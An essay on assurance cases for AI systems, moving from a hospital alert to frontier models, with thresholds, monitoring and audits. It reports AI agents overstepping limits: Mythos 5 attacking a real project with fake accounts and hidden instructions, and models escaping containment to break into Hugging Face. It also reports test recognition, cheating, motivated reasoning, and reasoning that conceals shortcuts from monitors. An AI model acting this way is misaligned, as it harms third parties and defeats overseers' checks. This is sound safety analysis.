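Haddon-Cave's broader criticism is that people writing military safety cases set out to argue that equipment was safe when they should have looked for reasons why it might not be. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to keep this bias out of a safety case.

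Haddon-Cave also criticised the volume of paperwork, which is still a problem. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* reports that offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites the review's conclusion that a careful case would have prevented the loss, and takes this as evidence that safety cases are crucial. That doesn't quite follow, because equally careful engineers might have noticed the pipe without writing a safety case.

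### Guarding against bias

Developers can respond to confirmation bias by making the search for defeaters part of their work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want them to search vigorously and record how they resolved each defeater. Gohar and colleagues proposed a standard card for these records and tried it in two case studies.

AI can suggest defeaters too. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 defeaters that an AI system produced for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Human reviewers scored parts of each defeater as missing, generic, or specific and reasonable. A generic doubt such as "the data may be wrong" is easy to produce and dismiss, whereas a specific one, such as "two of these 9,310 patients may have deteriorated" for R1, gives someone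 a particular thing to check.

Another response is to have someone independent challenge the safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted the military to write its own cases, with a major role for the people who use and maintain the equipment. They know it best, but they may also share the belief that it is "safe anyway". A hospital could have its nurses and engineers write the case and pay an outsider to look for flaws in it. The outsider should inspect the ward as well as the documents. A witness at an earlier British rail inquiry complained that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground.

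Measurable indicators can show that a claim has stopped being true after approval. The hospital already has one for R1, which is met when the alert misses nine or more of the last 36 deteriorating patients. A claim without an indicator could stay in the file for years after it became false.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Nobody has yet shown that assurance cases improve safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on such cases themselves, call the evidence weak in *Safety Cases*. The main study of effectiveness they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports from large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes.

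*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) has the same limit. Its participants found assurance cases useful for explaining safety arguments and managing safety issues across disciplines, but lacked good tools and experienced staff. Their opinions don't show whether fewer accidents happened. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) also describes the question as unsettled.

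Better evidence would be hard to collect because serious accidents are rare, companies seldom publish their safety cases, and no company will pay to assure the same system twice just for a comparison. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a study that would compare safety cases with two alternatives, a detailed log of hazards and the documents that an aviation software standard requires. The study would measure how well engineers understood the hazards, and then count software-related safety events over five years.

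Most other safety methods also lack such evidence, so its absence is a poor reason to prefer one of them. Writing the case for R1 was worthwhile because it showed how easily two unrecorded deteriorations could reverse the result. But a director shouldn't treat a system as safer just because it has an assurance case.

### BIG and R-BED

Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is a template for a complete AI safety case. A balanced case weighs safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the ethical, social and technical reasoning, so a reviewer can trace how a claim in one area affects the others. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which starts from hazards and matches the effort to the risk.

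The template links four arguments about ethics, the safety of the whole system, models trained for a specific purpose, and general-purpose models, for which some AI developers now write their own safety cases. On the ward, the ethics argument would have to address patients who speak little English and so may have shorter notes. The team could then trace that concern to the training data and to R1, which sets no separate threshold for those patients.

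Srivastava's R-BED framework, published in November 2026, sorts evidence under 13 headings in three groups: technical failures, the controls around the system, and the consequences. Strong evidence in one group cannot make up for weak evidence in another. Each claim is marked as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable, and the approver then chooses to deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate or stop.

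Eight rules limit that choice. For example, nobody may fully deploy a system while a claim about a serious harm is unresolved. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so changing a component affects only the evidence that lists it. Human oversight counts as a safeguard only after someone has measured how well it works, so the hospital could not count nurses' rounds just because they are scheduled.

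Srivastava demonstrates the rules on an invented AI agent that issues refunds. Testers plant instructions in 20 notes, and three of the notes make the agent request a refund above its limit. In 25 forced attempts, no such refund goes through. However, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, above the 10% maximum set in advance, so the claim stays unresolved. After the team adds an independent check outside the model, 60 attempts also produce no failures, and the bound falls to 6%. The rules still allow only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, because there is no evidence yet from real use.

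The two frameworks could work well together. BIG is better at revealing questions that a technical team might not ask, but it gives the director no firm rule for refusing a release. R-BED provides such a rule and also specifies what happens after an update. However, its rules check only the record, and Srivastava acknowledges that a system could satisfy them all and still be unsafe if the tests were poor. R-BED also has not yet been tested in practice.

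### Questions for the approver

The director doesn't need to repeat the team's work, but should ask about each activity's results and about the failures it could not have detected:

| | Questions about the results | Failures it could not have detected |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How many attempts were there, including failed ones? How many wrong outcomes in the records would reverse the result? | Failures in kinds of patient missing from the sample, and attacks nobody tried |
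| Verification | Which requirements still lack evidence? Which version do the proofs cover? | Harm from a requirement that is wrong or missing |
| Validation | Who used the alert, on which shifts, and what did they do when it fired? | Harms too rare to appear in the pilot, and habits that take longer to form |
| Monitoring | Who responds to each alarm, and when did someone last test it? | Harm that nobody records, and declines too small for the number of cases so far |

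Testing, verification, validation and monitoring can all miss the same failure. If staff often fail to record a certain kind of deterioration, every count of missed patients will be too low. The director should therefore ask for at least one source that doesn't depend on the ward's own records, such as the intensive care unit's log of emergency admissions. If that log includes patients whom the ward listed as stable, the director should delay the release until someone has recalculated R1.

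## Assuring general-purpose models

The medical director has to approve one use of the alert. The company that developed the alert's large language model, which reads the nurses' notes, has a harder job because it also sells the model to programmers, lawyers and students. Many of them will use it in ways the company never considered.

General-purpose models have no complete specification to verify against, because nobody can write down the right answer to every request a lawyer or student might make. Validation is also difficult because these models have no single use to check. NIST's definition of validation requires knowledge of the user and the context, so under that definition a developer can't validate such a model in general. A test result is informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use, which is harder to assume for the most capable models because they can often detect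 when someone is testing them.

### What developers do instead

Because developers can't show that a model suits every use, they look for the worst things anyone could do with it. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how companies set thresholds for cyberattacks. Companies typically start from the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and consider what tools, skills and resources different attackers would need to cause them.

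OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide which to adopt, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

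One advantage of thresholds is that a developer can set them before the test, like the hospital's pass rules. But developers also revise them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, as Astra approached the Critical level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, includes updated thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Such changes can be reasonable, since nobody has much experience of setting these limits. Still, a developer should be able to defend a new threshold without mentioning the latest model's results, as the chief nurse would have to if the hospital changed R1.

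A behaviour specification, which is a published set of rules for how a model should act on matters such as honesty and what to refuse, partly replaces the missing specification of correct outputs. Testers can write prompts designed to make the model break each rule and count how often it does. The rules leave a lot to judgement, so two graders may disagree about whether an answer was honest. A rule also gives no assurance unless someone tests whether the model follows it, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

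Developers can partly validate a model through staged release, giving it first to their own staff, then to selected customers and then to everyone, and looking for problems at each stage. OpenAI used this approach with a model built for long tasks, and paused access after the model took actions its users had not wanted. The company built a new monitoring system and tested it by replaying a small set of the cases. The system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity.

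This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because a monitor built in response to known failures should do well on them, just as a retrained alert should do well on patients its predecessor missed. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the "low-severity" cases, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments.

### Developers and deployers

The hospital does not have to assure the language model for every use, but it can't leave its own use to the developer either. A reasonable division of the work looks like this:

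| | Developer of the model | Firm that deploys it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Dangerous abilities, and resistance to known kinds of attack | Accuracy and security on the firm's own cases |
| Verification | Behaviour compared with the published rules | The software and permissions around the model |
| Validation | Early use by staff and selected customers | Whether the system helps the people it is for |
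| Monitoring | Misuse across many accounts, and faults in the service | Outcomes, drift and incidents in the firm's own setting |

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This is sensible, but some risks depend on more than one party. If someone plants an instruction for the model in a patient's notes, the developer controls how the model responds to it, and the hospital controls who can write in the notes. Each could assume the other has dealt with the problem.

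The developer can also make the hospital's evidence out of date by changing the model. The hospital should therefore buy access to a fixed version, with enough notice before the developer withdraws it to repeat the tests. Repeating R1 on the planned-surgery wards could take ten weeks if the hospitals need fresh records, so a month's notice would be too short.

### The July incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. A model that lacks tools or refuses to help may seem less capable than it is, so AISI tested models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. This practice contributed to a serious incident in July 2026.

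In a UK AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it tried to attack a real software project instead. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

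Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI acknowledged that its own choices about the test had partly enabled this conduct, and has since improved its isolation and monitoring.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated "personas". If it attacked only because of a reasonable mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately,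 they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 30%. An operator would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where the model might follow it more often.

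Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently carried out attacks that they said, when asked, would cause harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. The replays also started the other models from a summary of an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned, so they measure willingness to continue an attack better than willingness to start one. A second evaluation, with 100 new simulated scenarios, avoids that problem, and other models attacked there too.

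This gap makes asking a model questions an unreliable way to check it against a behaviour specification. Mythos 5 would have passed such a check despite failing in practice. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training, meant to make it act as its developer intends, may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training.

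The model's written reasoning was also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these had been ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers therefore suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on with its task.

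### Test recognition

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's experiments, but their outputs also mentioned more often that someone might be testing them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues think recognition may explain part of it for Claude Opus 5.5, the one model that did not show the gap. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be informative.

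A model that recognises a test may attack more freely because it concludes that nothing is real, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, or it may hold back because it concludes that someone is checking whether it behaves well. A tester who records only that the model mentioned a test cannot tell these two effects apart.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the second kind can matter. Suppose a model attacks in 2% of runs when it thinks someone is checking its conduct and in 20% of runs when it does not. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its overall attack rate is

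$$0.2\times2\%+0.8\times20\%=16.4\%.$$

Suppose its successor has the same two rates but detects 80% of the tests. Its overall rate is then 5.6%, so it appears about three times as safe, although it behaves the same way whenever it does not detect a test.

Evaluators can estimate the attack rate in real use by reweighting, as the hospital did for day and night patients. If the successor suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, its expected attack rate is about 19%. This estimate requires knowing which runs the model recognised as tests. Evaluators usually search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, which misses any recognition it doesn't write down. They can also wrongly attribute a lower attack rate to recognition, because a crude scenario may be both easier to recognise and less likely to prompt an attack.

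Experiments give better evidence than sorting the runs afterwards. Evaluators can compare two versions of the same scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. They can tell the model that a situation is real or simulated, though this may not change whether the model treats it as a test. They can also replay records of real work to the model. Some researchers look inside the model for a pattern of activity linked to recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether behaviour gets worse. They also need to suppress an unrelated pattern for comparison, because almost any interference can change a model's behaviour.

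None of these methods gives a precise correction. When they disagree, it is safer to rely on the highest estimate of bad behaviour than on the average. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's output included a claim that the situation was simulated, partly because some models produce the same claim during real use.

### Measuring how often agents cheat

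An attack on a stranger's software is an extreme case of a more common problem, in which an agent breaks the rules of its task to get a better result. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. A second model reads the record of each run and labels the violations, but it misses some, so AISI treats the counts as lower bounds.

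A cheating rate also depends heavily on which scenarios the testers choose. In an invented example, testers run two models equally often in each of 25 scenarios. Each model cheats in only one scenario, the first every time and the second a fifth of the time, so their overall rates are 4% and 0.8%. With a different set of scenarios, the second model could have the higher rate. A gap between 4% and 50% would be much harder to attribute to the choice of scenarios, because a model with a 50% rate would have to cheat in more than half of them. Even when a model's rate is very low, testers cannot tell from it how much of the model's good conduct depends on recognising the test.

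### Monitoring written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A developer can have another model read this text and flag any plan to cheat or cause harm. This can catch a problem before the model acts and reveal intentions that the action alone would not. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, so the company evidently values it highly.

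The method works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and motivated reasoning can prevent that. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid arguments would have made its actions look acceptable.

If a developer penalises a model during training for writing about cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or just by writing about it less. Google found that it had accidentally applied such a penalty in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the findings in October, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

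During that run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, as measured by the frequency of related terms. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes a 26% increase in features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut. He quotes a comparable run in which the training process could not see the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. That comparison makes the penalty the most likely reason the model mentioned shortcuts less.

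If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, it would have taken 11 silently and 89 openly. At the end it would have taken 126, 46 silently and 80 openly. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a fall of more than half, while the number of shortcuts rose by about a quarter and the number of silent ones about quadrupled. A careful reader would still have found most of the shortcuts, because 80 of the 126 were open.

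Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Without such penalties, the reasoning may contain offensive or dangerous text that the developer has to hide from users. That drawback seems worth accepting, because a developer that trains away the warning signs may not notice that it has lost them. Even without such training, some models can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is especially good at this, and that nobody knew when the model was released because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

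Deployers can protect themselves by checking a model's actions as well as its reasoning. The hospital's second score helps because it is based on vital signs alone and does not depend on the language model's explanation of its reasoning.

### OpenAI's release reviews and safety cases

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI tightened its rules after the incident.

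OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the new arrangements. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) gives a detailed account of its three stages. A model has to pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
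| Internal use | Staff, for ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers and the public | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

In the research stage, OpenAI does not rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains models without an internet connection and has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, so that engineers can find gaps in the containment. Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, it has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easy it is to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of real programming work, which a model should find harder to recognise as a test than an invented scenario.

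An incident in September shows the value and limits of monitoring. An agent in training used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

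OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would not shorten the time people take to decide, which seems to have caused most of the delay in September. Jobs now also stop automatically when the monitor detects internet access, which is the more useful change.

OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, the structured arguments described earlier, for training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have structured safety documents before they continue any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new abilities bring unexpected behaviour. The existing documents therefore do not yet meet the standard the company has set for itself.

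### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's August report contains the closest thing to a public safety case for a general-purpose model. It argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, was low. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

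METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

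The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself, because an argument based on a model's limited capabilities no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, which happened every few months in 2026. Unless Anthropic can strengthen the rest of its argument, the same reasoning could fail for a later model even if the company's safety work gets no worse.

Anthropic had already conceded part of this in its report, which lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but removed nothing, and its feedback changed none of the conclusions.

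The October review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and cannot veto publication of their analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on extensive non-public data, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer and an outside reviewer can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when both have a great deal of data.

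OpenAI similarly announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. But auditors with full access still need definite claims to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

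### The EU code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out such claims more systematically than most company documents. Developers can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that do not sign must show compliance another way.

Its chapter on transparency applies to general-purpose models broadly. Developers must document each model and give the firms that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The hospital's supplier could use this information to learn which uses the developer has ruled out, but it would still need its own results for R1 and R4.

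The chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers of these models have to:

- publish a summary of a safety framework that defines levels of risk and explains what they will do at each one
- assess at least four risks, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation
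- test models with methods that bring out their full abilities and reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms
- use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions
- send the EU's AI Office a report on the model that explains why the risk is acceptable
- keep monitoring after release, and report serious incidents within deadlines that range from two to 15 days

These duties closely match the thresholds, tests and reviews that the largest developers already describe. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with the code and a similar law in California.

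The code lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable but requires it to justify the decision. It sets no maximum probability for any of the four risks. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce, but nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to check whether a model meets it.

Its focus on models that companies put on the market may also be too narrow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might evade oversight. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was still in research, so a safety assessment that began shortly before release would have come too late.
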